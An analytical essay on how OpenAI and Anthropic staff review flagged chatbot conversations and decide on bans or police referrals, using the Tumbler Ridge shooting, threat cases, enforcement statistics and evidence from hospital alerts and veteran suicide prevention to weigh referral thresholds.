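The best model found 66% more of these patients than the version without laboratory results when the clinician worked one day a week, but only 34% more when the clinician worked five days, because seeing more patients makes up for poor ranking. Using the weaker version five days a week found almost twice as many of these patients as using the best model only on Mondays, but the clinician had to be paid for the extra days. If a visit prevents 10% of readmissions, the best model on Mondays would save about $302,000 after paying the clinician, compared with $273,000 for the weaker version five days a week.

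The LACE and HOSPITAL scores rank patients about as well as the model without laboratory results, but they did poorly on the Monday schedule because they are only available on the day a patient goes home. The clinician therefore never saw anyone discharged on a Tuesday. A misuse flag can also be raised too late or wait too long for review. If reviewers take five days to reach a correct flag and the user acts after three, the review can't prevent the harm.

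More general work on this trade-off tends to favour capacity over accuracy. *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Perdomo, 2023) compares the gain from helping slightly more people with the gain from predicting slightly better who will benefit. In the simplest model, the ratio of the first gain to the second is the square root of the share of variation that the predictions explain, divided by the share of people who can get help. If both shares are 1%, the ratio is 0.1 ÷ 0.01, or ten in favour of helping more people, before counting what each improvement costs. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo, 2025) studied programmes that look for the worst-off people, using data on German jobseekers. It found that more screening usually beats better prediction unless the predictions explain almost none or almost all of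 the variation.

Neither result applies to police referrals, because Perdomo limits the analysis to help that benefits most of those who get it, and Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues assume that a false positive does no harm. Reading flags is closer to the cases they had in mind, since a mistake there does less harm. But their guarantees apply when the group being sought is at least as large as the number screened, or makes up at least 15% of the population. In the invented example, reviewers read about 100 times as many flags as there are dangerous users, so better prediction could still be the better investment.

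### The riskiest cases may not be the ones to read first

Ranking flags by risk puts the most likely true cases first, but to prevent the most harm, a company should rank them by how much a response would change the outcome. The two rankings can differ. Suppose one user is 60% likely to be planning an attack but already has a weapon and has stopped using the chatbot, so a referral would prevent the attack only 5% of the time. Another user is 20% likely to be planning an attack but is at an early stage, so a referral would prevent it 40% of the time. Referring the first user prevents 0.03 attacks on average, and referring the second prevents 0.08. Referring the second user is more likely to be a mistake, but it is still the better choice if an attack is 100 times as bad as a mistaken referral.

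*Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) found a difference of this kind in a field experiment with more than 53,000 college students, which tested reminders to renew financial aid applications. In one year, 37% of students filed early without a reminder, and reminding everyone raised that by 6.4 percentage points. Targeting the students least likely to file was detrimental, and targeting those in the middle worked best. Reminding half the students, chosen by the researchers' preferred method, kept about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone, while reminding a random half would keep 50%.

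This pattern does not always hold. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) used five randomised trials, on grants to poor families in India, job training, sore throats after surgery, headaches and class sizes. In most of them, people at higher risk benefited more on average, but the benefit varied a lot for reasons unrelated to risk. Choosing people by expected benefit worked much better than choosing them by risk when the model could estimate the benefit accurately, but the researchers achieved that accuracy only by giving the model part of the outcomes in advance. With the information actually available in most of the trials, the model could not estimate individual benefits well.

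Past records show what happened to each person with the response or without it, but never both, so benefit is much harder to predict than risk. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives this as one reason to keep using risk. Another is that many people think those in the greatest danger deserve help first. An AI company that has not run a trial of its referrals has even less evidence than Sharma and Wilder had. It can reasonably start by ranking cases by risk, as long as reviewers can move a case up when there is clearly still time to act, or down when there is not.

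### Why a successful alert can make its model look inaccurate

When staff act on a model's predictions, they change the outcomes that researchers later use to check it. In the invented hospital table from earlier, the model sent alerts on 24 patients who would develop sepsis and 96 who would not, and missed 16. If staff respond to the alerts and prevent sepsis in half of the 24, the records will show only 12 correct alerts and 108 false ones. The PPV will appear to fall from 20% to 10%, and the sensitivity from 60% to 43% (12 of the 28 patients who still develop sepsis), even though the model has not changed and staff have prevented 12 cases of sepsis.

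Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this with a real model of deterioration on hospital wards. They took patients who had set off an alert but received no intervention, assigned simulated interventions to some of them, and removed the bad outcome in some of those cases. As the simulated interventions became more common and more effective, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.24. It fell far below 0.5, the value for random guessing, because the patients who still came to harm were mostly those with low scores. A hospital that saw such a decline might replace the model, or retrain it on records in which patients saved because of its alerts appeared never to have been in danger.

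A model can also look more accurate because acting on its predictions harms patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that wants to reduce the use of radiotherapy in patients dying of cancer, so it reserves the treatment for those whom a model expects to live longest. The model predicts early death for patients with fast-growing tumours. But those tumours respond best to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients it would have helped. They die sooner, which makes the model look even more accurate. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove, for a simplified setting with two groups of patients, that a model whose predicted probabilities are correct both before and after doctors start using it has not improved any decisions, because either treatment stayed the same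 or it changed only where the change made no difference.

They suggest that a helpful model's effect on the outcomes it predicts could change how we interpret results such as those of Wong and colleagues. This effect is unlikely to explain the low AUROC at Michigan, where the researchers excluded stays with live alerts, but it may have affected the Houston results.

Researchers can correct for the effect if they know how many harms the response prevented. In the hospital table, adding the 12 prevented cases to the 12 recorded ones restores the PPV of 20%. Ansari and colleagues derive corrections of this kind that worked well in simulations, but these require a sound estimate of how well the response works. Unrecorded differences between patients who received the response and those who did not could bias that estimate. The share of patients without an alert who stay well needs no correction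 if the model influences care only through its alerts.

An AI company would have the same problem if it judged its flags by whether the users went on to commit violence. If a referral prevented an attack, the flag would count as false. The company could instead ask reviewers whether the conversations showed a real plan, since a later police visit would not change the answer. But that would repeat the mistake of scoring a classifier by whether it agrees with its reviewers.

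## How AI companies' staff review flagged accounts

These calculations use invented figures, and OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the real ones. Both companies have described how they review flags and released some totals. Police and court records contain a little information about the cases the companies report.

### From flag to response

OpenAI reviews its most serious flags twice. It says the first reviewers work in secure systems with limited access to users' information, but doesn't specify the limits. If they find signs of serious real-world harm, staff investigate further and assess the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Kaiser Permanente's alerts also went to a second person, a nurse who could examine the patient, but OpenAI's staff can't meet the user.

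Most of OpenAI's responses involve only the user, who can appeal a ban. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) describes two milder responses that the company announced on October 30, 2026. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat if the user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens several times.

OpenAI can also contact someone close to the user. Parents who have linked their account to their teenager's may get a notice if the software and reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress. Since July 2026, they also get an alert if OpenAI closes the teenager's account over violence. Parents can't read the teenager's conversations. In April, OpenAI said adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact for it to notify.

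Anthropic has published less about its reviewers. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) says that, for the parts of Claude the Act covers, the company finds violations through its own detection systems and user reports. The website AI Productivity says that Anthropic's employees cannot read conversations by default, with exceptions for users who consent and for reviews by designated safety staff. Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* says the company may use flagged conversations for safety research and to improve its safety models.

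Anthropic can warn, suspend or ban a user who breaks its rules. Its privacy policy, quoted in *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, 2026), also lets it give personal data to the police if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or to property. Users can't tell from the policy which of these cases Anthropic will actually report.

Neither company's description includes the detailed criteria for calling the police, the number of reviewers, the share of flags they dismiss or how long a flag can wait. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, complains that Anthropic's policies don't explain who makes the decision, how fast or against what threshold. Companies have a good reason to keep detailed criteria secret, because a dangerous user could exploit them, but that reason hardly applies to waiting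 times or dismissal rates. The nurse in Kollef's trial had 20 minutes to respond to an alert, and neither AI company has published a similar limit.

### Misuse that depends on the chatbot

Closing an account works best when the user needs the chatbot to carry out the harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cyberattacks, scams and other operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of the cyberattacks, AI carried out or coordinated parts of the attack, so Anthropic could interrupt it by cutting off access. The company also used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and shared intelligence with authorities and other companies where appropriate.

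Human review may still come too late. In one of these attacks, the intruders stole data in bulk within hours of first gaining access. In another, they went from a stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A reviewer who read the flag the next morning could ban the account and help warn the victim, but the data would already have been stolen. Software that refuses or stops a dangerous reply has a better chance of preventing such a theft than a person reading a queue of flags.

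Even a quick block prevents only the harm the chatbot would have added. Anthropic calls this added harm "uplift" and tries to judge it by how much faster, wider or deeper an attack became with AI. If a criminal would have stolen 1,000 records without Claude and 10,000 with it, blocking Claude protects at most 9,000 records, and fewer if the criminal switches to another AI system.

Closing an account may not stop someone who plans violence, since they may not need the chatbot to carry it out. OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes a man who repeatedly typed detailed plans to kill his ex-girlfriend. If OpenAI had only closed his account, he would still have been free to act on them, and the company would no longer have seen what he wrote. OpenAI instead reported him to the FBI, and police arrested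 him. According to the entry's AI-generated summary, this "plausibly prevented harm". The qualifier is fair because nobody can know whether he would have acted.

In cases like his, the benefit of a flag depends on police, relatives or clinicians. OpenAI acknowledged this in its October statement, saying they have the authority, context and "real-world reach" that an AI company lacks. A company can stop more cyberattacks by blocking requests faster, but it has little control over how well a police referral works, and the police may never tell it what happened.

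Some users fall into both groups because they plan violence and want practical help with it. OpenAI's new limits address the practical help. ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, and will stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even if they show no violent intent. These limits don't require anyone to judge whether a particular person is dangerous, so they cannot lead to a mistaken police visit. But they also withhold information from many students and other curious people who would never hurt anyone.

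### Bans, appeals and child-protection reports

Anthropic's enforcement grew sharply between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The appeal figures for 2025 come from Anthropic, and No AI Lockout's *Public Data. Public Sources* reproduces the company's total for bans in that period:

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
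| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Share of bans appealed | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 3.3% | 10.6% |

Users appealed about as often as before, but their appeals succeeded three times as often. The totals don't show whether this happened because Anthropic banned more people by mistake, became more willing to reverse bans, or banned a different mix of users.

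The bans also cover much more than dangerous conduct. Anthropic can ban people for breaking its commercial terms or for using Claude in a country where it does not offer the service. The company doesn't break down the total by reason or say how many bans a person reviewed. At about 63,000 bans a day, reviewing each one for five minutes would take more than 5,000 hours daily, so software probably makes most of these decisions.

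Between January and June 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 child-protection reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports. Of these, 12,614 came from matches with known images of abuse, 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for new images, and 193 concerned grooming, trafficking or imminent danger to a child. Anthropic doesn't account for the remaining 254. It reported 5,005 pieces of content in the previous six months, but one report may cover several pieces, so the two totals are not directly comparable.

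A report in a smaller category may do more to protect a child than one in the largest category. A match with a known image is strong evidence of a crime, but the abuse in the picture may have happened years ago. The 193 other reports are more likely to concern a child who could still be protected. If that number doubled while matches with known images fell by a tenth, the total would fall even though the reports might protect more children.

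### OpenAI's 200 police referrals

OpenAI also said in its October statement that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, and that these were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not say which countries or agencies received the referrals, how many led to arrests or charges, how many users or conversations they came from, or how the total compared with earlier quarters.

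The same number of referrals could have very different results. Suppose 150 of 200 referred users would have carried out an attack, and a referral stops 30% of such people. The referrals prevented 45 attacks. If only ten of the 200 would have attacked, the referrals prevented three, and OpenAI reported 190 people who were not going to hurt anyone. If the police already knew about all the dangerous users and would have stopped the same ones anyway, the referrals prevented none.

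To tell these cases apart, outsiders would need to know how many referrals were correct and what happened after them. They would also need to know how many flags reviewers dismissed, with an estimate of how many of those involved dangerous users. Without these figures, even a trend would be hard to interpret, because a rise to 400 referrals could come from better detection, a lower referral threshold, more users or more people planning violence.

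OpenAI supported its claim with links to two news reports. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

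His detention began around June 20, counting back from August 13, so OpenAI must have made this referral before the third quarter began. That means it is not one of the 200, though it may still be a good example of what a referral can do. The man's lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. The replies could matter a great deal, for instance if they showed that he was writing a story with ChatGPT.

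OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, and a new edition every six months. The report is meant to explain how the company trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to violence and other safety threats, and how well its safeguards work. OpenAI says it will include anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data", but has not specified which data. Rijo points out that the company has not committed to publishing the number of bans or a breakdown of referrals by country. The benefit would remain as uncertain as it is now if the report offered only several detailed success stories and another total.

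### Threats that Anthropic reported

Anthropic does not publish an equivalent figure. It reports how many government requests for user data it receives, but that count excludes warnings it sends to the police on its own initiative. Outsiders know about these warnings only from a few cases that reached the news.

In August 2026, a Claude user in San Francisco claimed to have bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Brinsa, citing the San Francisco Standard's account of the police report, writes that the man sent the message on a Friday afternoon and that Anthropic alerted the police at nine o'clock the following Tuesday. Anthropic also banned the account. The man told the newspaper he had been joking, and by September 4 the police had not arrested or charged him.

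On September 26, a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office, and a day later allegedly wrote that she had a new gun. According to Constantin's account of the arrest report, Anthropic's software monitors for key phrases and threatening content, and the messages were severe enough to go to a human review team, which reported them. Deputies arrested her at home. She later said she uses AI like a diary. Court records show a felony charge filed on September 30 under a Florida law against written threats of mass shootings or terrorism.

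In the third case, a South Korean man in his forties became annoyed with Claude's answers on November 24 and threatened to blow up Anthropic's headquarters and to send explosives as freight, according to Kim (2026), in *앤트로픽 AI 쓰다가⋯남양주 살던 40대, 美 FBI에 정보 넘어간 사연은?*. Anthropic told the FBI, which contacted the South Korean police. Officers went to his home on December 2 with a tactical unit on standby. They found no explosives, accepted that he posed no risk and closed the case on the spot. He had apparently made the threat in jest, according to a report from the news agency AFP carried by New Vision, *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026).

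None of these cases shows that Anthropic prevented an attack. The Florida charge concerns the threat itself, so even a conviction would not establish that the woman was going to shoot anyone. An arrest is a process measure, like an order for antibiotics. The cases also don't show that the reviewers judged poorly. They had only the text, and a written threat followed by news of a gun would worry most people.

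The response was slow in at least two of the cases. In San Francisco, more than three days passed between the message and the call to the police, which was enough time for someone with a rifle to carry out a shooting. It is unclear from the reports whether the delay was in flagging the message, reviewing it or deciding what to do about it. In the South Korean case, Kim writes that Anthropic passed on the message immediately, but officers reached the man eight days after he sent it. Faster review could not have fixed that delay. Direct contacts with local police might help, and OpenAI promised Canada in February 2026 that it would set them up.

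Two of the three threats were against Anthropic. The company has reason to take those seriously. Brinsa notes that, days after the August messages, guards stopped a man in its lobby who said that an executive would be killed. But how reviewers treat threats against their own company is a poor guide to how they treat threats against strangers. Newspapers are also more likely to cover an arrest or a raid than a referral that the police set aside, so the known cases may not be typical.

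### Whether to report earlier

The case for a lower referral threshold rests heavily on the attack in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where a user whom OpenAI had banned but not reported later killed eight people. Mother Jones (2026) reports that local police already knew of other worrying behaviour by the attacker, and that threat assessment specialists are seeing more high-risk cases involving chatbots.

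Police may be able to combine a weak flag with what they already know. Suppose a reviewer puts the chance that a user is planning an attack at 2%, which seems too low to act on. The police then find that the user has a type of record that is ten times as common among attackers as among other flagged users. That raises the chance to about 17%, a figure neither the reviewer nor the police could have reached alone.

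This argument is strongest if the police start by checking their records. Under the earlier assumptions, a referral was worthwhile if the reviewer was at least 3% sure. If a mistaken referral led only to a records check and did a tenth as much harm, the threshold would fall to about 0.3%. If it led to an armed raid that did five times as much harm, the threshold would rise to 14%. The company has to choose a threshold without knowing how the police will respond, and the South Korean visit suggests it can't assume the gentler response. Many weak referrals could also delay the urgent ones, as police have found with reports of child abuse.

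A company could also warn the person in danger. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit by a woman who says that OpenAI knew her stalker was dangerous. According to the suit, OpenAI deactivated his account after a flag for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and a human team reviewed it the next day. The account included a chat titled "Violence list expansion" and logs that named people he was targeting. She alleges that the company did not warn any of them or suspend his access. If this is accurate, a lower threshold for raising flags would not have helped her, because the software had already flagged his account and a person had reviewed it.

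Opponents of earlier reporting object to the surveillance as well as the mistakes. Al-Sibai describes an angry reaction in 2025, when OpenAI disclosed that it scanned conversations and might report some to the police. People tell chatbots things they would not tell anyone else, as the Florida woman's comparison with a diary suggests, and some of what they write is anger or fantasy. OpenAI accepts a version of this argument when users write about suicide. CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that the company does not automatically refer conversations about self-harm to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. The reason to treat threats against others differently is that the possible victims have not chosen to take the risk.

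Fear of the police could also reduce the number of people reviewers can help. In the earlier example with one million users, reviewers who referred every true case they saw made nine correct referrals, up from 6.3. If a third of the dangerous users then stopped telling the chatbot about their plans, the number would fall to six, slightly below the original 6.3. The chatbot would also lose the chance to calm those users or direct them to help. Nobody knows how many people would react this way.

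Some of the privacy criticism overstates how much has changed. *Anthropic's new privacy policy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the "good-faith belief" clause that took effect in July 2026, and the post's full title claims that good faith now "replaces a warrant". But the earlier wording, which ConductAtlas reproduces, already let Anthropic disclose data when it judged this necessary to protect someone's health and safety. Anthropic still requires governments to provide valid legal process, such as a subpoena or warrant, except in emergencies that may lead to imminent physical harm or death.

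The critics have a better point when they say the clause is too broad. The clause also covers serious harm to property and the prevention of fraud "or other illegal activity", so Anthropic could use it to report people who aren't threatening anyone. A company that wanted only to stop violence could write a narrower rule.

OpenAI says it tries to balance safety against privacy and other civil liberties. Anthropic told the San Francisco Standard that the August referral was "our safeguards process working as intended". That may be true, since the process is meant to catch threats before anyone knows whether they are serious. But Anthropic could say the same whether a referral saved a life or sent police to the home of a man who had lost his temper with a chatbot.

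## The Tumbler Ridge case: a banned account and no call to police

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in northern British Columbia. Staff reviewed the conversations and banned the account but did not tell the police. On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before shooting herself. The attack wounded another 27 people, according to the Government of British Columbia (2026).

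1News (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after it learned of the shooting. The Wall Street Journal then revealed the earlier ban. Canadian ministers summoned the company to Ottawa on February 24. Two days later, OpenAI disclosed in a letter to the AI minister, Evan Solomon, that Van Rootselaar had used a second ChatGPT account, which the company had discovered only after her name became public.

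The parents of a critically wounded girl sued OpenAI on March 9, according to the Associated Press (2026). In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police, and about a week later seven families of victims sued in San Francisco. Students, teachers and a principal who were at the school filed thirty more lawsuits on September 2. The province sued on September 21. It is seeking money towards the cost of recovery and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

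OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the families' and witnesses' cases, arguing that they belong in British Columbia (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Because this argument is about where to hold the trial, a ruling in OpenAI's favor won't settle whether its staff should have called the police.

### What OpenAI admits and what it disputes

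The two sides agree on more than the number of lawsuits suggests. The table draws on OpenAI's letter and on Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, which covers both the complaints and the company's reply:

| Question | OpenAI | The lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| Did software flag the account in June 2025? | Yes | Yes, for "gun violence activity and planning" |
| Did staff consider a police referral? | Yes | Yes |
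| How serious were the conversations? | Serious enough for a ban, but without "credible and imminent planning" | A credible threat against real people |
| What did the safety team recommend? | No clear public answer | Telling the RCMP |
| Who decided against it? | Not Chris Lehane, the head of global affairs | Lehane or someone under him, with Altman's approval |
| Did she open another account? | Yes, but the company learned of it after the attack | Yes |

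One complaint makes the claim about Lehane "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but can't yet prove. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called the claim absolutely false and said the investigators and lawyers who handle referrals report to him. He also denied that public relations played any part.

Kwon's denial is narrower than it may seem, however, because in the passages that Bond and MobileSyrup (2026) quote, he doesn't say whether any of the reviewers wanted to call the police. Edelson, the law firm representing the victims, writes in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and that some of them wanted to call. If five of the 12 had favoured a call, for example, the plaintiffs could say that leadership overruled safety staff, while OpenAI could say that it had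 weighed different views before deciding.

The conversations would help most, but OpenAI has refused to give them to the province, according to Weichel (2026), *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*. The province still describes them as "explicit, flagged threats", apparently relying on other people's accounts, since its complaint cites the Wall Street Journal and whistleblowers.

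### Where the failure may lie

The software can hardly be blamed for what happened in June 2025, because it flagged the account about eight months before the attack, far more warning than any hospital alert gives. But OpenAI also had a system for spotting banned users who came back, and it missed her second account. The company has not said what she wrote there or whether the software flagged any of it. If she went on describing violence and the software did not flag it, detection failed on that account.

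If the plaintiffs are right about the review, the people who read the conversations understood the danger, and the failure came when someone with more authority rejected their advice. In that case, better classifiers and better-trained reviewers would not have helped. If OpenAI is right, staff applied the company's standard and the case did not meet it, so the standard itself should be examined.

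OpenAI's threshold for referring a user to police was an "imminent and credible" risk of serious physical harm to others. Even if a reviewer in June 2025 had known that this user would attack a school the following February, few people would have called an attack eight months away imminent. A rule that requires imminence can therefore exclude the cases in which police have the most time to act.

There are reasons to require that a threat be imminent. A prediction about next week is usually more reliable than one about next year, and police can do little about a person who has not yet done anything. According to the Edelson law firm, OpenAI also told the Globe and Mail that too many referrals could distress young people when officers turn up unannounced. Van Rootselaar was 17 or 18 at the time. But whether a referral is worthwhile depends on how likely an attack is and how useful the referral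 would be. Distance in time should count only as far as it reduces either of these, and a strict imminence requirement counts it a second time.

The ban closed one account but left her free to open another. Keeping her off ChatGPT might have lowered the risk if the model she used, GPT-4o, played a crucial role in the attack, as the April lawsuits allege (Michigan Public, 2026). It would have made no difference if she would have attacked anyway. The ban may also have kept OpenAI from seeing a later warning. Staff could have left the account open and monitored it, but ChatGPT would then have kept responding to someone they suspected of planning a shooting.

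There is the least evidence about what the police would have done. Local officers already knew of other worrying behaviour, so a report from OpenAI might have prompted them to act. They might have removed guns from the home or found her psychiatric care. They might equally have visited once in June, heard that she was joking and closed the case, as the South Korean police did with the man who threatened Anthropic. Any action they took would have had to remain effective for eight months to prevent the attack.

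OpenAI argues in its motion that much of the evidence on causation is in British Columbia, with police officers, mental-health providers and school officials, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). The Korean lawyer Jung (2026), in *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, writes that nobody has yet established how specific the conversations were, who decided against reporting them, or whether a report would have stopped the killings.

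If there was a serious mistake, it was still most likely the decision not to refer the account to police, because OpenAI now says it would report the same account. Whether a report would have prevented the eight deaths depends on what the police would have done.

### What OpenAI changed

In its February letter, OpenAI said it had already made its referral criteria more flexible. It promised the Canadian government direct contacts with the police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks on the thresholds at which its software flags violence. It also said ChatGPT would point users in distress to help in their region.

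According to the letter, the work on the criteria took place "several months ago", with no more specific date. Global News asked when the changes took effect and had received no answer when it reported on the letter. The date determines whether OpenAI could have applied the new criteria, before the attack, to people it had already banned. If the criteria were in force by the end of 2025, OpenAI had weeks to do so, and her account met them.

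Solomon later asked for a search of that kind. Osman (2026), in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*, reports that on March 5 he wanted the company to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the RCMP. OpenAI has more than a billion users, so the number of messages could be enormous. It would make more sense to begin with accounts that staff had banned for violence and considered referring.

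### Whether Canada will require reports

Canadian ministers said in February that they would legislate if OpenAI did not change its protocols quickly, according to The Logic. On June 10, the government introduced Bill C-34, which contains a proposed Digital Safety Act. The bill would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly and require crisis intervention protocols for cases of self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026). Such a protocol could mean showing the user a helpline number, and would not necessarily require the company to call the police.

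British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted (The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026)). The bill was still a proposal on October 19, when the government tabled a statement on its compatibility with the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. That statement, Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill affects. A law requiring companies to give police private conversations would probably have to meet the same test, which allows no more intrusion than is reasonably necessary.

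Experts disagree about whether reporting should be compulsory. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the shooting shows the risk of letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. The law professor Geist (2026) would rather make companies more open about what they do, as he argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*.

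Much would depend on the penalties. If a company faced a heavy fine for each attacker it failed to report and nothing for a mistaken report, its safest course would be to report almost everyone its software flagged. Jung writes that under Korean law, a company may face a negligence claim if it stays silent and a privacy claim if it reports. Jung also points out that a company that looks for dangerous users may carry more legal responsibility than one that never looks. A badly drafted law could make that worse and give companies a reason to stop looking.

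### An account that staff may have restored

The reviewers of Van Rootselaar's account upheld the software's flag and banned the account. Reviewers can also reverse the software's action, and the stalking lawsuit reported by Bloomberg Government seems to describe such a case. The plaintiff alleges that OpenAI deactivated the man's account the day before a human team reviewed it, but also that the company did not suspend his access. Both can be true only if he got the account back, presumably because the reviewers thought the flag was wrong. No court has established that this happened.

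If it did, human reviewers removed a protection that the software had put in place, and the woman would have been safer if nobody had looked at the flag. That is a weak reason to abolish review, because many of the users whose bans Anthropic overturned had probably done nothing wrong. To find out how often restoring an account is a mistake, a company would have to track what a sample of restored users did next.

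### What cases known by their outcome leave out

Both of these cases became public because someone was harmed or said they were. We can't calculate an error rate from cases found this way. Suppose two companies' referrals always prevent attacks. Reviewers at the first see 100 users who would attack if not stopped, and refer 90. Reviewers at the second see 20 and refer ten. Each company misses ten attackers, which leads to ten attacks and ten news stories, but the first missed 10% of the dangerous users and the second missed 50%.

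Attacks also reveal only one kind of mistake, dismissing a flag that should have gone to the police. A list of killings that followed dismissed flags leaves out the cases where a reviewer wrongly sent police to an innocent person's home. After each attack, a company that relied on such a list alone would only ever have reason to lower its referral threshold.

Hindsight can also make a correct decision not to refer a user look like a mistake. Suppose 1,000 users a year write something as alarming as Van Rootselaar did, and five of them go on to attack someone. Each user's risk is 0.5%, below the roughly 3% at which a referral became worthwhile in the earlier worked example. A reviewer who referred none of them would have followed the rule correctly, and five attacks would still have occurred. Anyone who then read one attacker's conversations would find warnings in them, but the conversations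 of the 995 who did nothing would contain the same warnings. If 50 of the 1,000 attacked, the risk would be 5% and the reviewer should have referred them all. Van Rootselaar's conversations would read the same in either case, so judging the decision requires knowing what share of the users who wrote similar things went on to attack someone. OpenAI has not published how many users wrote such things.

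OpenAI's statement that it would refer the account today has the same weakness, because the people who made that judgement knew about the shooting. Anyone carrying out the review that Solomon requested would also know about it, and would probably refer more users than they would have in 2025. The review could show how many extra referrals the new criteria produce, but not how many of them were right.

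A written recommendation from June 2025 would be much better evidence. If safety staff did advise calling the RCMP, they didn't know what would happen, so hindsight can't explain their concern. The recommendation still wouldn't prove that their judgement was generally reliable, since the same staff may have recommended referring many people who never hurt anyone. Jung argues that companies should keep a tamper-proof record of the reasons for each decision and who approved it. Such records would be most useful if they covered the flags that staff dismissed as well as those that ended in a lawsuit.

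## Human review of flags in suicide prevention, child protection and child-abuse reporting

Cases that reach the news can't show how well a review system works overall. Researchers have looked more broadly at three American systems that resemble AI misuse review more closely than a hospital ward does. In all three, the harm is rare and depends on what people decide to do, and the reviewer often needs someone else to act.

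### Suicide prevention among veterans

The US Department of Veterans Affairs runs a national health system for former members of the armed forces. Since 2017, its REACH VET programme has estimated patients' suicide risk every month from their diagnoses, medicines, use of care and earlier suicide attempts. The software flags the patients at each facility whose scores are in the top 0.1%.

A coordinator at the facility sees the names on a dashboard and contacts each patient's clinician. The clinician is expected to reconsider the patient's treatment and get in touch to offer more help, such as closer contact or a safety plan for crises. Staff record these steps on a standard form, so the department knows how often they happen. Staff tried to reach 43% of flagged patients in March 2017 and 86% in December 2018. Of the 6,624 patients flagged in December 2018, they reached 4,020, or 61%.

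It is hard to measure what this achieved, because patients often enter the top tier around the time of a crisis and many would improve anyway. McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, dealt with this by making several comparisons at once, using records of 173,313 people. They compared flagged patients in the six months before and after the flag, and did the same for patients in the next risk tier, whom the programme did not cover. Then they repeated both comparisons with patients from 2014 and 2015 whom the model would have placed in the same tiers. The table shows the change in the share of patients with a recorded suicide attempt:

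| | Top 0.1% | Next 0.2% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the programme existed | −7 points | −3 points | −4 points |
| With the programme | −10 points | −4 points | −6 points |

The share of patients with a recorded suicide attempt fell by ten percentage points among those in REACH VET. It also fell by seven points among the earlier patients, whom nobody contacted through the programme, so a simple before-and-after study would have overstated the programme's effect by crediting it with the whole ten-point fall. Subtracting the changes in the other groups leaves a reduction of two points, or about 800 fewer patients with a recorded attempt among the 40,816 in the programme.

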